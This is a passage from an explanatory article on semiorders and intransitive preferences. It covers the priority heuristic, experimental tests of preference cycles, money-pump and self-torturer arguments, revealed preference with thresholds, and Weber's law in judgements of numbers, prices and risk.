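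Manzini and Mariotti generalize this argument in an axiom they call Reducibility. For any collection of menus, there must be two options x and y such that removing y from a menu that contains x never changes what the person chooses, as long as the shorter menu is also in the collection. When there are finitely many options and a researcher observes a choice from every menu, the choices fit some lexicographic semiorder exactly when they satisfy this axiom. The axiom is weak in that x can make y irrelevant without being chosen. For example, a diner might rule out steak tartare whenever pizza is on the menu, but order pasta.

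### The priority heuristic

In 2006 the psychologists Eduard Brandstätter, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig made the lexicographic semiorder into a complete recipe for choosing between gambles, which they called the priority heuristic. For gambles with two possible gains, it has three steps:

1. Compare the smallest gains. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest prize on offer, rounded to a convenient number such as 10, 20 or 50, take the gamble with the better minimum.
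2. Otherwise, compare the chances of getting the smallest gain. If they differ by at least 10 percentage points, take the gamble where that chance is lower.
3. Otherwise, take the gamble with the bigger top prize.

The threshold for money grows with the stakes, as Weber's law would suggest, and the threshold for probability is fixed. Brandstätter and his colleagues opposed fitting either threshold to the data, so the heuristic makes definite predictions. In Tversky's gambles the smallest gain is always zero, and each step from a to e adds about 4 percentage points to the chance of winning. The heuristic predicts that most people will take the bigger prize when the gambles are one or two steps apart and the better chance when they are three or four steps apart, so they will choose a over c, c over e, and e over a.

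The heuristic did well on published data, including Kahneman and Tversky's. Because it was meant to describe what most people do, it also made it important to know how often cycles occur, a question Tversky had left open.

### How many people have cyclic preferences?

Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, gave Tversky's gambles to hundreds of people without selecting them first. In two versions of the first experiment, one with the original prizes and one with prizes 100 times as large, the screen gave the chances as numbers. A second experiment showed them as pie charts, with or without the numbers. The table gives the share of people who met Tversky's preliminary criterion, or a close equivalent:

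| Group | How they saw the chances | People | Met the criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky, preliminary session | discs | 18 | 44% |
| Tversky, unselected students | discs | 36 | 36% |
| Students, original prizes | numbers | 417 | 8% |
| Students, prizes 100 times larger | numbers | 327 | 9% |
| Students | pie charts | 160 | 17% |
| Students | pie charts and numbers | 161 | 6% |
| Internet volunteers | pie charts | 201 | 27% |
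| Internet volunteers | pie charts and numbers | 139 | 19% |

In both versions of the first experiment, the majority took the better chance in all ten pairs, and the priority heuristic predicted that choice incorrectly in seven of them.

Even the shares in the table are probably too high, because a few careless choices can make a person meet the criterion by accident. To separate errors from real cycles, Birnbaum and Gutierrez presented every pair twice. A person who errs on a given choice with probability e reverses herself with probability 2e(1 − e), so if 32% of people reverse themselves, the error rate is 20%. The researchers used these error rates to estimate how many people truly had each pattern of preference. With the original prizes in numbers, 3% truly had the predicted cycle on a, c and e, and 2% had the reverse cycle. Only 5 of the 417 students showed the predicted cycle both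 times, while 220 twice preferred e to c and c to a. With pie charts alone, the estimate for the predicted cycle rose to about 6%, clearly above zero.

Birnbaum and Gutierrez explain the remaining cycles by the limits of what people can see. People who can't see a difference between two pie charts treat the chances as equal, and then weigh chances against prizes in the ordinary way. Tversky's cards may have made this more likely. One step in the chance of winning turns the edge of a slice by 15 degrees if the other edge is fixed at the vertical, but Tversky centred his slices on the vertical, so each edge turned by only 7.5 degrees. This explanation keeps a threshold on an attribute, but it is a perceptual threshold of the kind Weber studied, and printing the numbers mostly removes it. The explanation is incomplete, because one earlier study found cycles at Tversky's rate in a small group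 who read the gambles as text, and the internet volunteers who saw numbers still met the criterion fairly often.

Tversky's data could also come from a person whose preferences are never cyclic but change from day to day. Suppose she ranks the gambles a, c, e on a third of occasions, c, e, a on another third and e, a, c on the rest. Two times in three, she chooses a over c, and she chooses c over e and e over a equally often. This looks like a cycle, although her ranking is always transitive. Any one ranking can agree with at most two of these three choices, so the three probabilities can't add up to more than 2 under such a mixture. For Tversky's first subject, the highest total for any three gambles was 2.15, but with 20 choices per pair, a deviation of about 0.17 is expected from chance. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober reconsidered his data in *Transitivity of Preferences* and concluded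 that unambiguous evidence of intransitivity was lacking.

### Small differences that add up

A lexicographic semiorder may produce no cycle on a given set of gambles, so the rarity of cycles doesn't refute it. For example, a person whose threshold for chances is very low will rank Tversky's gambles by the chance of winning. Birnbaum (2010), in *Testing lexicographic semiorders as models of decision making*, looked for predictions that hold for any thresholds and any order of the attributes.

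One prediction is that two differences too small to decide a choice separately can't decide it together. Theories of overall utility imply the opposite. Argenziano and Gilboa's consumer, who has a separate threshold for each good, doesn't notice a gain of 0.7 jnds in bread alone or in cheese alone, but if her utility is additive between grid points she notices both together. Birnbaum offered 242 students these choices:

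| Riskier gamble | Safer gamble | Chose the safer |
|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of $100, otherwise $50 | 50% chance of $51, otherwise $50 | 11% |
| 10% chance of $100, otherwise $50 | 50% chance of $51, otherwise $50 | 33% |
| 90% chance of $100, otherwise $0 | 50% chance of $51, otherwise $10 | 22% |
| 10% chance of $100, otherwise $0 | 50% chance of $51, otherwise $10 | 79% |

Cutting the chance of the $100 or lowering the minimum gains alone doesn't persuade most people to switch to the safer gamble, but doing both does. No lexicographic semiorder on these attributes allows a person to choose the riskier gamble in the first three rows and the safer one in the last. If the minimum gain decided the last row, it would also decide the third, and if the chance decided the last row, it would also decide the second. Yet 99 of the 242 students made exactly these choices, which was the most common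 pattern. Eight made the choices the priority heuristic predicts.

Another prediction is that an attribute on which the two gambles are equal can't affect the choice. In a test with 153 students, one gamble paid $95 or $5, the other paid $55 or $20, and both had the same chance of paying the higher amount. The safer gamble was chosen by 83% of students when that chance was 1%, 71% when it was 10%, 49% at 50%, 22% at 90% and 17% at 99%. We would expect this pattern if people multiply chances by prizes, or do something close to it. No rule that uses only the differences between the gambles on each attribute can explain it, so additive difference models fail this test too.

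Birnbaum also tested whether a decisive attribute stays decisive when the others change. He compared the answers of 238 students with 480 versions of the lexicographic semiorder, which covered every order of the attributes and every relevant range of thresholds. Of the 119 students who answered all eight questions the same way twice, 15 gave answers that matched at least one version. Ninety-six gave answers that matched Birnbaum's own model, in which people average the utilities of the outcomes and give extra weight to the worse ones. He had set its parameters before collecting the data.

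### What defenders reply

Brandstätter and his colleagues had already noted that the priority heuristic predicts poorly when one gamble's average winnings are more than twice the other's. They could therefore treat it as a theory of hard choices and reply that several of Birnbaum's choices are easy. *Testing process predictions of models of risky choice* develops this reply. People make trade-offs in easy choices, but perhaps by simple rules, such as treating all outcomes as equally likely, rather than by weighting and adding. In interviews the paper cites, people who chose the gamble with the higher average had rarely calculated it, and gave reasons such as "30% just won't happen".

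The reply works for some of the evidence. But Tversky's gambles differ in average winnings by at most 25%, and the predicted cycles failed to appear in them. In the test where both gambles had the same chances, the averages differed by less than a factor of two in four of the five choices. Birnbaum adds that when Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig themselves repeated some of his earlier choices in Austria in 2008, using gambles with similar averages, the heuristic predicted fewer than half of the majority answers. The reply also faces a difficulty in principle, because a person who uses the heuristic only for hard choices must first identify which choices are hard, and if she does this by comparing averages, she has already combined the attributes.

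The evidence against attribute thresholds as a general account is strong for gambles but much weaker for other choices. A prize has no value without some chance of winning it, so people have an obvious reason to combine the prize with its probability, but an employer has no comparable reason to multiply IQ by experience. Birnbaum's tests didn't cover choices like the one between college applicants, where a person may well treat two scores as the same because she doubts that the difference is real.

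The failure of these models also does not show that preferences are always transitive. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, built lotteries around the Steinhaus–Trybula paradox and found that cycles could be the most common pattern. The paradox arises, for example, with three lotteries that each pay one of three equally likely amounts. The first pays 2, 4 or 9, the second 1, 6 or 8, and the third 3, 5 or 7. The first beats the second in five of the nine possible pairs of results, the second beats the third in five, and the third beats the first in five. Someone who always picks the lottery more likely to pay the larger amount will therefore choose in a cycle, even though all three pay 5 on average and she can tell all the amounts apart.

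## Whether a rational person can have intransitive indifference

Luce thought that a rational person's strict preferences must be transitive but their indifference need not be. Critics reply that a dealer can exploit someone with intransitive indifference, much as a money pump exploits someone with cyclic preferences.

### Four hundred free swaps

Suppose the coffee drinker always likes less sugar better and holds cup 0. A dealer offers to swap it for cup 1, free of charge, and he agrees because he can't tell the two apart. The dealer then offers cup 2 for cup 1, and so on. After 400 swaps the drinker holds cup 400, which has five cubes of sugar. He clearly prefers cup 0, so he pays a coin to get it back, and the dealer can start again.

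In the usual money pump, the victim strictly prefers what the dealer offers at every step, so he can refuse only by acting against his preferences. No dealer can do this to someone whose preferences form a semiorder. Strict preference in a semiorder is transitive, so a chain of trades he strictly prefers can never return him to where he began or leave him worse off. The coffee drinker makes 400 swaps out of indifference and only one out of preference, so he could refuse any of the 400 without acting against his preferences.

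This weakens the charge a good deal, since a drinker who keeps his cup whenever he is indifferent loses nothing. But his preferences don't require him to keep it. If he tosses a coin each time, he still reaches cup 400, after about 800 offers on average. To avoid this, he needs a further rule, such as refusing any cup that is noticeably worse than one he has already held. With k = 10%, that rule stops him at cup 10.

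Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, accepts that the usual pump fails here and tries to repair it. One repair assumes that a person who is indifferent between X and Y will prefer X if Y is made slightly worse. This assumption turns intransitive indifference into a cycle of strict preferences. But anyone with a threshold will reject it, since the change may be too small to notice. A traveller might be indifferent between free trips to Austin and Boston, and remain indifferent if the Boston trip costs a dollar.

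Gustafsson answers this difficulty by arguing that someone with such stubborn indifference is open to another pump. It requires three options, each preferred to the next, and a fourth that the person ranks neither above nor below any of them. The third semiorder condition forbids this pattern. The pump may therefore work on someone who finds Austin and Boston hard to compare, but not on someone whose only limitation is a fixed threshold.

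### Ranking cups through a third cup

The drinker could also refuse the first swap, because indirect ranking puts cup 0 above cup 1. Cup 11, with 1.11 cubes of sugar, is the first cup he can tell apart from cup 0. He can't tell it apart from cup 1, because a cup needs more than 1.111 cubes to be noticeably sweeter than cup 1. Cup 0 is therefore noticeably better than cup 11 while cup 1 is not, which is evidence that cup 0 is better than cup 1.

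Comparison with a third cup puts x above y if x is preferred to that cup and y isn't, or if that cup is preferred to y but not to x. This ranking would be useless if one cup could put x above y while another put y above x, but the semiorder conditions prevent that.

- Suppose x beats a but y doesn't, while y beats b but x doesn't. Condition 2 rules this out, because it requires x ≻ b or y ≻ a. It also excludes the mirror image, in which one option beats only x and another beats only y.
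- Suppose x beats a but y doesn't, while c beats x but not y. Then c ≻ x ≻ a, and condition 3 requires y to be worse than c or better than a. It is neither, so this can't happen either. Swapping x and y gives the only remaining case.

For any two options, either one ranks above the other or they tie. If x ranks at least as high as y, then x beats everything y beats, and everything that beats x also beats y. If y also ranks at least as high as z, then both conditions hold between x and z. The ranking and its ties are therefore transitive, so the ranking is a weak order, as Scott and Suppes showed.

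In the coffee series, indirect ranking separates 396 of the 400 neighbouring pairs. The other four are near the sweet end, where no sweeter cups remain that could separate them. For example, cups 394 and 395 are noticeably worse than exactly the same cups.

It is less clear that a difference in sugar that nobody can taste should count. It should if the drinker cares about sugar because of his teeth, and he can read the amounts off a label. Gustafsson excludes this case by stipulating that the drinker cares only about taste. Then it seems odd for his preference between two cups that taste alike to depend on cup 11, which nobody has offered him.

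But at least one pair of neighbouring cups must differ in taste, even though the drinker can't detect it by comparing them. If every cup tasted exactly like the next, cup 0 would taste exactly like cup 400. Even if a cup has no fixed taste, only a range of impressions that varies from sip to sip, the impressions from cup 1 are slightly sweeter on average. This gives the drinker a reason to prefer cup 0, but such a weak one that having to reach across the table could outweigh it. Indirect ranking is therefore a sensible tie-breaker, but a person who never bothers with it isn't unreasonable when the stakes are a single cup.

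### A money pump made of gambles

Gustafsson has a second repair that puts more pressure on the idea that unnoticeable differences are worth nothing. Take cups 0, 8 and 16. The drinker prefers cup 0 to cup 16 and is indifferent between cup 8 and each of the others. A dealer now offers three gambles on a roulette wheel with red, blue and green sections of equal size:

| Gamble | Red | Blue | Green |
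|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | cup 0 | cup 16 | cup 8 |
| G₂ | cup 16 | cup 8 | cup 0 |
| G₃ | cup 8 | cup 0 | cup 16 |

Suppose he follows a dominance principle, preferring one gamble to another if it gives a better result in some possible event and a worse result in none. G₁ gives a better result than G₂ on red, and he can't tell their results apart on blue or green, so he prefers G₁. In the same way, he prefers G₂ to G₃ because of green, and G₃ to G₁ because of blue. These strict preferences form a cycle, so the ordinary money pump works.

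The drinker can avoid the problem by rejecting the principle. Each gamble gives him each cup with a probability of one third, so if he values gambles by their average utility, he is indifferent between all three. On a logarithmic scale, G₁ is better than G₂ by 0.148 on red, and worse by 0.071 on blue and 0.077 on green. Each loss is below his threshold of 0.095, but together they cancel the gain.

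But if he counts the two small losses, he can't also hold that a loss below his threshold is worth nothing. If he doesn't count them, the dominance principle is hard to reject and the dealer can exploit him. A rational person can therefore have intransitive indifference if it means only that he can't detect a difference, or that he doesn't think it worth acting on. He becomes open to exploitation if he takes unnoticeable differences to have no value at all.

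Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, objects that the roulette pump doesn't always work, because a person's preferences may depend on which event occurs. His example is a rock climber considering Mont Blanc (4,810 m), Monte Rosa (4,633 m) and Gran Paradiso (4,061 m), who doesn't know how fit he will be in a year. If he is in excellent shape, all three climbs will be equally dull, and if he is in mediocre shape, they will be equally horrendous. He will have a preference only if he is in fair shape, and then only between mountains whose heights differ enough. Gambles that depend on his fitness produce one strict preference and no cycle. Mongin argues that a roulette wheel doesn't help, because each colour still leaves his fitness uncertain.

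But the wheel does help. Colour and fitness together make nine possible events. If the colour alone decides which mountain he climbs, each gamble is better than the next one in the cycle when one particular colour comes up and he is in fair shape, and he is indifferent between them in the other eight events. The dominance principle, applied to all nine events, gives the same cycle as before.

### The self-torturer

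The dealer could also pay the drinker a cent for each swap. If the drinker's threshold applies to coffee and money together, a cent is too little to notice and he remains indifferent to each swap. If it applies only to taste, he notices the cent but not the sugar, so he strictly prefers every swap and still prefers cup 0 to cup 400. Like Tversky's employer, he now has a cycle of strict preferences, which a semiorder can't represent.

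Quinn (1990), *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, builds a famous puzzle on this structure. A man wears a device that gives him a constant electric shock. Its dial runs from 0, which is off, to 1000, which is agony. He gets $10,000 each time he turns the dial up by one setting, and he can never turn it down. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so at each step he prefers to take the money. At setting 1000 he has $10 million and would gladly give it all back to be free of the pain.

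The preferences of Quinn's self-torturer seem ordinary. Most people would take $10,000 for a change they can't feel, and most would refuse any sum for a lifetime of agony. Yet if he follows his preferences one step at a time, he ends up with an outcome he thinks is worse than the one he started with.

Arntzenius and McCarthy (1997) reply in *Self torture and group beneficence* that the neighbouring settings don't really feel the same. Suppose the man first has a trial period in which he tries the settings in varied orders and describes each as "slightly painful", "moderately painful" and so on. Since he describes the two ends of the dial differently, some neighbouring settings must differ in how often he uses each description. He might call one setting moderately painful 3.7% of the time and the next 4%. He should then expect more pain at the higher setting, and at some point on the dial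 $10,000 will no longer make up for the extra pain.

The argument doesn't depend on carrying out the trial, which would need about 33,000 tries at each setting to detect a difference between 3.7% and 4% at two standard errors. He knows without any trial that the thousand small increases add up to agony, so they can't all be harmless. If values simply add up, and the thousand steps together harm him more than ten million dollars would benefit him, then the average step harms him more than $10,000 would benefit him.

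Tenenbaum and Raffman raise several objections in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*. The self-torturer may care only about how he feels now, and the words he would use on other occasions don't make him feel a difference now. The puzzle also remains if he can just barely feel each step, because it still seems reasonable to accept a large sum for a slight increase in pain. Arntzenius and McCarthy answer that each further payment is worth less to him as he gets richer, so he will eventually refuse. Tenenbaum and Raffman point out that he might not refuse until he is worse off than at the start, and that larger payments would delay his refusal.

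They also describe a smoker for whom each cigarette brings the same pleasure and the same small, independent chance of causing cancer. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, a hundred cigarettes carry a risk of about 0.1%, while 200,000, or twenty a day for 27 years, carry a risk of about 86%. On the standard theory, a person with stable preferences should smoke either all of them or none, yet someone who smokes a few and then quits seems sensible. This example is less damaging than it looks, because it assumes that the hundred-thousandth cigarette is as enjoyable as the first. If the pleasure declines, the standard theory also allows a person to smoke for a while and stop.

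The most important objection concerns isolated choices. Suppose Barry has chronic back pain, equal to the pain at some high setting of the dial. Researchers offer him $100,000 to take a single injection that will make the pain worse by an amount he can't feel, and they will make no further offers. Tenenbaum and Raffman think he may surely accept. They conclude that a good theory must let a person take the money in any isolated choice but require her to stop before the end of a series. The standard theory can't do both, because it treats a choice between two neighbouring settings the same way whether the choice is isolated or part of a series.

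Tenenbaum and Raffman's own solution starts from vague projects, which have no definite point of completion. Writing a book takes many sessions of work, but skipping any one session wouldn't prevent the book from being written. Staying out of serious pain is similar, because no single turn of the dial defeats the aim, but too many turns do. So the self-torturer has to stop somewhere, but she doesn't have to stop at any particular setting.

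Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, replies that this can't justify revising the theory of rational choice if such projects are only instances of the sorites. The mistake would then be to think that one more step never matters, which is just as tempting with the grains in a heap. This seems right for steps that nobody can feel. Judgements about isolated choices are least trustworthy when the differences are below the threshold, as in Barry's case. His injection makes his pain slightly worse, and the standard theory lets him accept it as long as $100,000 is worth more to him than avoiding the extra pain.

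*Intransitive Preferences, Vagueness, and the Structure of Procrastination* (MacIntosh 2010) argues that it is not irrational to have intransitive preferences or to choose by them, even though the money pump seems to show otherwise. Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that the self-torturer also has views about the series as a whole. If she could choose once from all the settings, she would never choose the last one, which is where her choices between neighbouring settings lead her.

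### Choosing from a menu

The coffee drinker also avoids the much worse cups when he sees all his options at once. Suppose he may choose any cup unless another on the table is noticeably better. With all 401 cups on the table, he can choose only from cups 0 to 10, and the worst of these has 10% more sugar than the best. On any menu, a person who follows this rule ends up with an option at most one jnd worse than the best available. The free swaps take him all the way to cup 400 because after each swap he no longer compares his cup with the earlier ones.

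Choosing from menus by this rule does conflict with a standard condition of consistency. Take the buyer of coffee beans again, with her 10% threshold. Offered bags of 100 and 106 g, she may take either. If the shop adds a bag of 112 g, it noticeably beats only the 100 g bag:

| Menu | Acceptable choices |
|---|---|
| 100 g, 106 g | 100 g, 106 g |
| 100 g, 106 g, 112 g | 106 g, 112 g |

Lecture slides from Columbia University divide the usual requirement on choices into two axioms. Axiom α requires that if someone would choose an option from a menu, she would still choose it after other options are removed. The buyer satisfies this axiom, since removing bags can't make a remaining bag worse by comparison. Axiom β requires that if two options are both acceptable, adding more options leaves both acceptable or neither. She violates β, because adding the 112 g bag eliminates the 100 g bag but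 not the 106 g bag. van Rooij (2011), in *Revealed preference and satisficing behavior*, traces an equivalent pair of conditions to the economist Kenneth Arrow. Choices that satisfy both axioms always come from a weak order, so anyone whose indifference is intransitive must violate at least one.

The buyer violates β because she learns something from the larger menu, which is a poor reason to call her irrational. The violation looks strange because the third bag doesn't affect which of the other two is heavier, but comparing them both with it gives her an indirect ranking, and so a reason to drop the 100 g bag. If she had thought of the comparison earlier, she could have taken the 106 g bag from the start.

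van Rooij gives up the assumption that people look for the best option at all. His chooser sorts each menu into options that are clearly good, clearly bad or neither, and prefers x to y if she would call x good and y bad when she sees just the two of them. He states four constraints on this sorting and proves that preferences of this kind form a semiorder exactly when some sorting satisfies them. Semiorders therefore suit someone who wants an option that is good enough as well as someone who wants the best but can't see small differences.

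### What purchases reveal

Economists usually have to infer a shopper's preferences from what she buys at various prices and incomes. In the standard theory, the inferred preferences should be a weak order. Jamison and Lau (1973), in *Semiorders and the Theory of Choice*, worked out the corresponding theory for a shopper with a threshold, giving necessary and sufficient conditions on demand for the preferences it reveals to form a semiorder. They published a correction in 1975.

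Purchases can be evidence for or against a threshold. Any fixed threshold implies the semiorder conditions, so if purchases reveal a pattern that those conditions forbid, no fixed threshold can explain them, however large it is.

In *The Nature of Equilibrium with Semiordered Preferences*, Jamison and Lau (1977) went on to study markets in which everyone's preferences form a semiorder. They showed that an economy in which people trade goods still has an equilibrium, provided that preferences don't depart too far from convexity, the usual assumption that people like mixtures of goods. But prices determine who gets what less precisely, since a range of allocations can fit the same equilibrium. The equilibrium prices also form a region instead of isolated points, so relative prices can move a little in any direction and still be equilibrium prices.

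Dziewulski (2017) made the theory easier to apply to real data, which are always finite. He found a condition that holds exactly when a semiorder can explain a shopper's choices from a finite list of budgets. This result extends Sydney Afriat's 1967 theorem, which does the same for ordinary utility. The method also constructs the preferences, so an economist can use it to infer the size of a shopper's just-noticeable difference from her purchases.

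## What experiments show about thresholds and Weber's law in choice

Purchases can reveal a threshold without revealing its source. Suppose a driver sometimes buys petrol at 1.50 a litre and sometimes at 1.51, from two stations on the same road. She may not have noticed the price difference, she may have noticed it but not cared about a cent, or she may slightly prefer the cheaper petrol but choose inconsistently because her attention wanders. Her receipts could look the same in all three cases, but only the second would involve a threshold on utility.

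### Whether indifference is transitive in repeated choices

To test whether indifference is transitive, researchers must let people report it. An earlier study by Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober made people choose one gamble from every pair. Regenwetter and Davis-Stober (2012), in *Behavioral variability of choices versus structural inconsistency of preferences*, added "indifferent" as an answer. According to the R documentation for their published data (*regenwetter2012*), each participant saw three sets of five gambles and compared every pair in a set 45 times. The gambles were of the kind Tversky had used to produce cycles.

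In their model, a person answers according to a weak order, which may be different each time. Her answers can therefore vary even though her preference and indifference are transitive at every moment. Five gambles make ten pairs, and with three possible answers to each pair there are 59,049 patterns of answers. Only 541 of these are weak orders, compared with 2,371 semiorders.

The model limits how often a person can give each answer. If a weak order ranks c above a, it must also rank c above b or b above a, for any b. So the share of trials on which she prefers c to a can't exceed the share on which she prefers c to b plus the share on which she prefers b to a. Luce's coffee drinker violates this limit because he always prefers cup 0 to cup 16 but never reports a preference between either of them and cup 8, which makes the first share 100% and the other two 0%.

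Regenwetter and Davis-Stober found that the choices in their experiment were consistent with a model in which preferences vary but are always weak orders. They called this model extraordinarily parsimonious for the behavioural sciences, and concluded that researchers should stop inventing intransitive theories and try to explain why preferences appear to be weakly ordered.

This is good evidence that a theory of choice between such gambles doesn't need intransitive indifference, but weaker evidence that people have no thresholds. Every weak order is also a semiorder, so a model of varying semiorders would fit at least as well. The case against that model is that its extra freedom isn't needed.

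### Whether the experiment could have found a threshold

The gambles had to be far enough apart that people would notice some differences, but close enough that they would miss others. If people noticed every difference or none, their preferences would form a weak order, in which indifference is transitive. If someone judges Tversky's original gambles by their average winnings and notices only differences above a fixed percentage, her indifference is intransitive for any threshold between about 5% and 26%. The spacing was therefore reasonable for a threshold of ordinary size.

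Noise is a bigger obstacle. Suppose the difference a person feels between two options varies from trial to trial, and she reports a preference only when it passes a margin. Let the gap between c and a equal the margin exactly, with b halfway between them:

| Margin, in standard deviations of the noise | Prefers c to a | Prefers c to b | Prefers b to a | Breaks the weak-order rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
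| 1 | 50% | 31% | 31% | No |
| 2 | 50% | 16% | 16% | Yes, by 18 points |
| 3 | 50% | 7% | 7% | Yes, by 37 points |

All three people have a fixed threshold, but the first person's answers pass this test. With 45 trials per pair, a violation of 18 points is less than two standard errors, so the experiment could easily miss it in a single person. A violation of 37 points is about four standard errors. The study is therefore evidence against sharp thresholds on these gambles, but it provides much less evidence about thresholds that are small compared with the noise.

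Birnbaum disputes the idea that a person draws a new ranking for every answer. He assumes that she keeps the same true preferences throughout a block of trials and departs from them only by mistake. The difference matters because percentages for separate pairs don't show which answers she gave in the same session. For example, one shopper might have a preference in one pair out of three in every session and be indifferent in the other two, with the pair and the direction changing at random. Her indifference is always intransitive. Another might be indifferent between all three options in two-thirds of sessions and rank them in a random order in the rest, so she always has a weak order. Yet both report a preference in each pair a third of the time, split evenly between the two directions. The example is contrived, since a real threshold would separate the same pairs every time. Defenders of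 the mixture model also reply that the trials in the forced-choice data pass a standard test of independence.

Other studies do little to settle the question. Davis-Stober, Brown and Cavagnaro (2015), in *Individual differences in the algebraic structure of preferences*, also used choices with an "indifferent" answer. They compared two models for each person separately, one with varying weak orders and the other with varying lexicographic semiorders. Neither model had Luce's single threshold on overall utility. *Ternary Paired Comparisons Induced by Semi- or Interval Order Preferences* (2011) provides tools for testing that threshold.

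*Transitivity Violations Undermine Rating Scales in Motivation Research* reports a simpler questionnaire study, in which 94 students compared motives in pairs and could call two of them equally important. Three motives allow 27 patterns of answers, of which 13 are transitive, so someone answering at random would violate transitivity about half the time. The students did so in 4% of cases on average, and 55 of them never did. This 4% includes cycles, so intransitive indifference can't have been more common than that. But motives don't differ by tiny steps, as the cups of coffee in Luce's example do. A student who cares a lot about interest and little about praise is nowhere near her threshold, so the low rate is weak evidence of how she would answer if she were.

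### Weber's law for numbers

The evidence for Weber's law is much better when people judge numbers than when they state preferences. *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (Khaw, Li and Woodford, 2021) reviews experiments in which people see clouds of dots too briefly to count them. The difference people need to tell which cloud has more dots grows roughly in proportion to the number of dots. Véronique Izard and Stanislas Dehaene found that when people estimate the number instead, the spread of their estimates grows in proportion to the average estimate. The law doesn't hold for about five dots or fewer, which people recognize at a glance.

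A simple model explains both results. A number n leaves an impression on the mind equal to ln n plus a random error, and the error has the same standard deviation, ν, for every n. The person judges the second cloud larger when its impression is larger, which happens with probability

Φ(ln(n₂/n₁) / (√2 ν)).

Only the ratio of the two numbers matters, so Weber's law follows. At the 75% criterion the Weber fraction is e^(0.954ν) − 1, or about 7% when ν is 0.07.

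Nobody needs to estimate a printed numeral, and Algom's objection that any child can tell 3 from 4 still stands. Dehaene answers that the brain represents numbers in several ways. It uses one exact representation for written arithmetic, another exact one for counting and remembered facts, and an approximate sense of size for quick comparisons and estimates. Some patients with brain injuries can no longer do simple sums but can still estimate fairly accurately. Healthy adults take longer to decide which of two numerals is larger when the numerals are close together on a logarithmic or nearly logarithmic scale.

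People can behave as if numerals were fuzzy in one task and exact in another. Khaw and colleagues don't expect anyone to choose $20 over $22 by mistake, because people can count to see which is larger. They expect fuzziness when a decision requires more than identifying the larger number. These experiments measure how well people discriminate quantities, so confusing 200 dots with 210 reveals nothing about a person's preferences.

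### Prices and savings

Estimating prices is closer to expressing a preference than estimating numbers of dots is. In 2002, Dehaene and Marques asked people to estimate what products cost. The spread of their answers grew in proportion to the average estimate, as it does for dots. People had learned the prices as exact figures but remembered them only approximately.

Marketing researchers had already applied Weber's law to prices, and Kent Monroe's 1973 review of how buyers perceive prices made the idea familiar. On this view, a shop has to cut the price of a television by more than that of a kettle for customers to notice. The psychologists Joseph Kamen and Robert Toman had challenged this use of the law in 1970. If Weber's law applied, a fixed gap of a few cents between well-known and cheap brands of petrol should matter less as petrol became more expensive. It mattered more to the motorists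 they surveyed. Kamen and Toman suggested that drivers have an idea of a fair price and resent paying more.

This result is hard to reconcile with Weber's law as a rule about what buyers will do. It is weak evidence about perception, because a motorist can read the exact difference between two posted prices. Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan argue more generally that with money it is more reasonable to speak of tolerating a change than of failing to perceive it. Someone haggling over a house may ignore a sum as large as her monthly salary.

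In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman published the best-known example of this tolerance. They asked people to imagine buying a jacket and a calculator, and told them that the calculator was $5 cheaper at another branch of the shop, twenty minutes' drive away. For one group the calculator cost $15 and the jacket $125, and for the other the prices were the other way round:

| Price of the calculator | Price of the jacket | Saving as a share of the calculator's price | Would make the trip |
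|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | $125 | 33% | 68% |
| $125 | $15 | 4% | 29% |

The effect has replicated, but it was smaller. In 2018 the Many Labs 2 project repeated the problem with different goods and updated prices on more than 7,000 people, and 49% would travel for the discount on the cheap item, compared with 32% for the same discount on the expensive one.

A threshold on overall utility can't explain these answers. Both groups had the same total bill of $140, the same saving and the same drive, so if $5 was too little to notice in one case, it was too little in the other. People seem to judge the saving against the price of the item it belongs to, which is closer to a threshold on an attribute than to Luce's semiorder. Everybody could read that the saving was $5, so the groups differed in how much they cared about it.

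The calculator problem doesn't clearly show a threshold, because people would give the same answers if a given saving counted for gradually less as the price rose. It also doesn't test Weber's law precisely. Under exact proportionality, someone who would just make the trip for $5 off a $15 calculator would want about $42 off a $125 one. To check this, a researcher would have to vary the saving at each price until half the people were willing to go.

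### Noise that looks like caution

Khaw, Li and Woodford applied the logarithmic model of number to choices between gambles in order to explain why people turn down small, favorable bets. In an experiment from 1951, for example, one person could pay 5 cents for an even chance of winning a prize. A fair prize would be 10 cents, but he was indifferent between betting and not betting only when the prize was about 10.7 cents.

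This is hard to explain with the usual theory, in which people are cautious because each extra unit of wealth adds less utility. Over a few dollars, a smooth utility function is almost a straight line. Someone with Bernoulli's logarithmic utility and $10,000 would give up a certain $31.40 for a 58% chance of a prize only if the prize were at least about $54.20. The fair prize is $54.14, so her caution raises the prize she requires by only six cents. The economist Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that if her utility curved enough to make her noticeably cautious about such sums, she would have to refuse extremely good bets on larger ones.

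In the model of Khaw and colleagues, caution comes from imprecision instead:

1. Each amount of money leaves an impression equal to its logarithm plus an error with standard deviation ν, just as a cloud of dots does.
2. The person corrects each impression towards the amounts that are typical of the situation, because an impression of an unusually large sum is more likely to be an overestimate. If the logarithms of typical amounts have standard deviation σ, the best correction shrinks differences in logarithms by the factor β = σ²/(σ² + ν²).
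3. She takes the gamble if the probability of winning, p, times her estimate of the prize, X, exceeds her estimate of the certain amount, C.

She is then indifferent when

X/C = (1/p)^(1/β).

Without noise, β is 1 and the person is neutral towards risk. Noise lowers β below 1, so she takes a gamble only if the prize is more than fair. Khaw and colleagues fit the 1951 choices with ν = 0.07 and σ = 0.26, which makes β about 0.93. A prize twice as large as the certain amount then seems only 1.91 times as large, so an even chance of it doesn't seem worth taking. She cares only about her expected wealth, and her caution comes from making the best estimates she can from noisy impressions of the amounts.

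The model predicts something very like Weber's law, that multiplying the prize X and the certain amount C by the same number doesn't change the chance that someone takes the gamble. Khaw and colleagues tested this on 20 Columbia University students, who each made several hundred choices between a certain amount and a 58% chance of a larger one. The certain amount took six values from $5.55 to $31.40, and the prize was between one and four times as large. They avoided round numbers so that students would judge the amounts instead of doing sums. They also repeated each choice, presenting the choices in random order.

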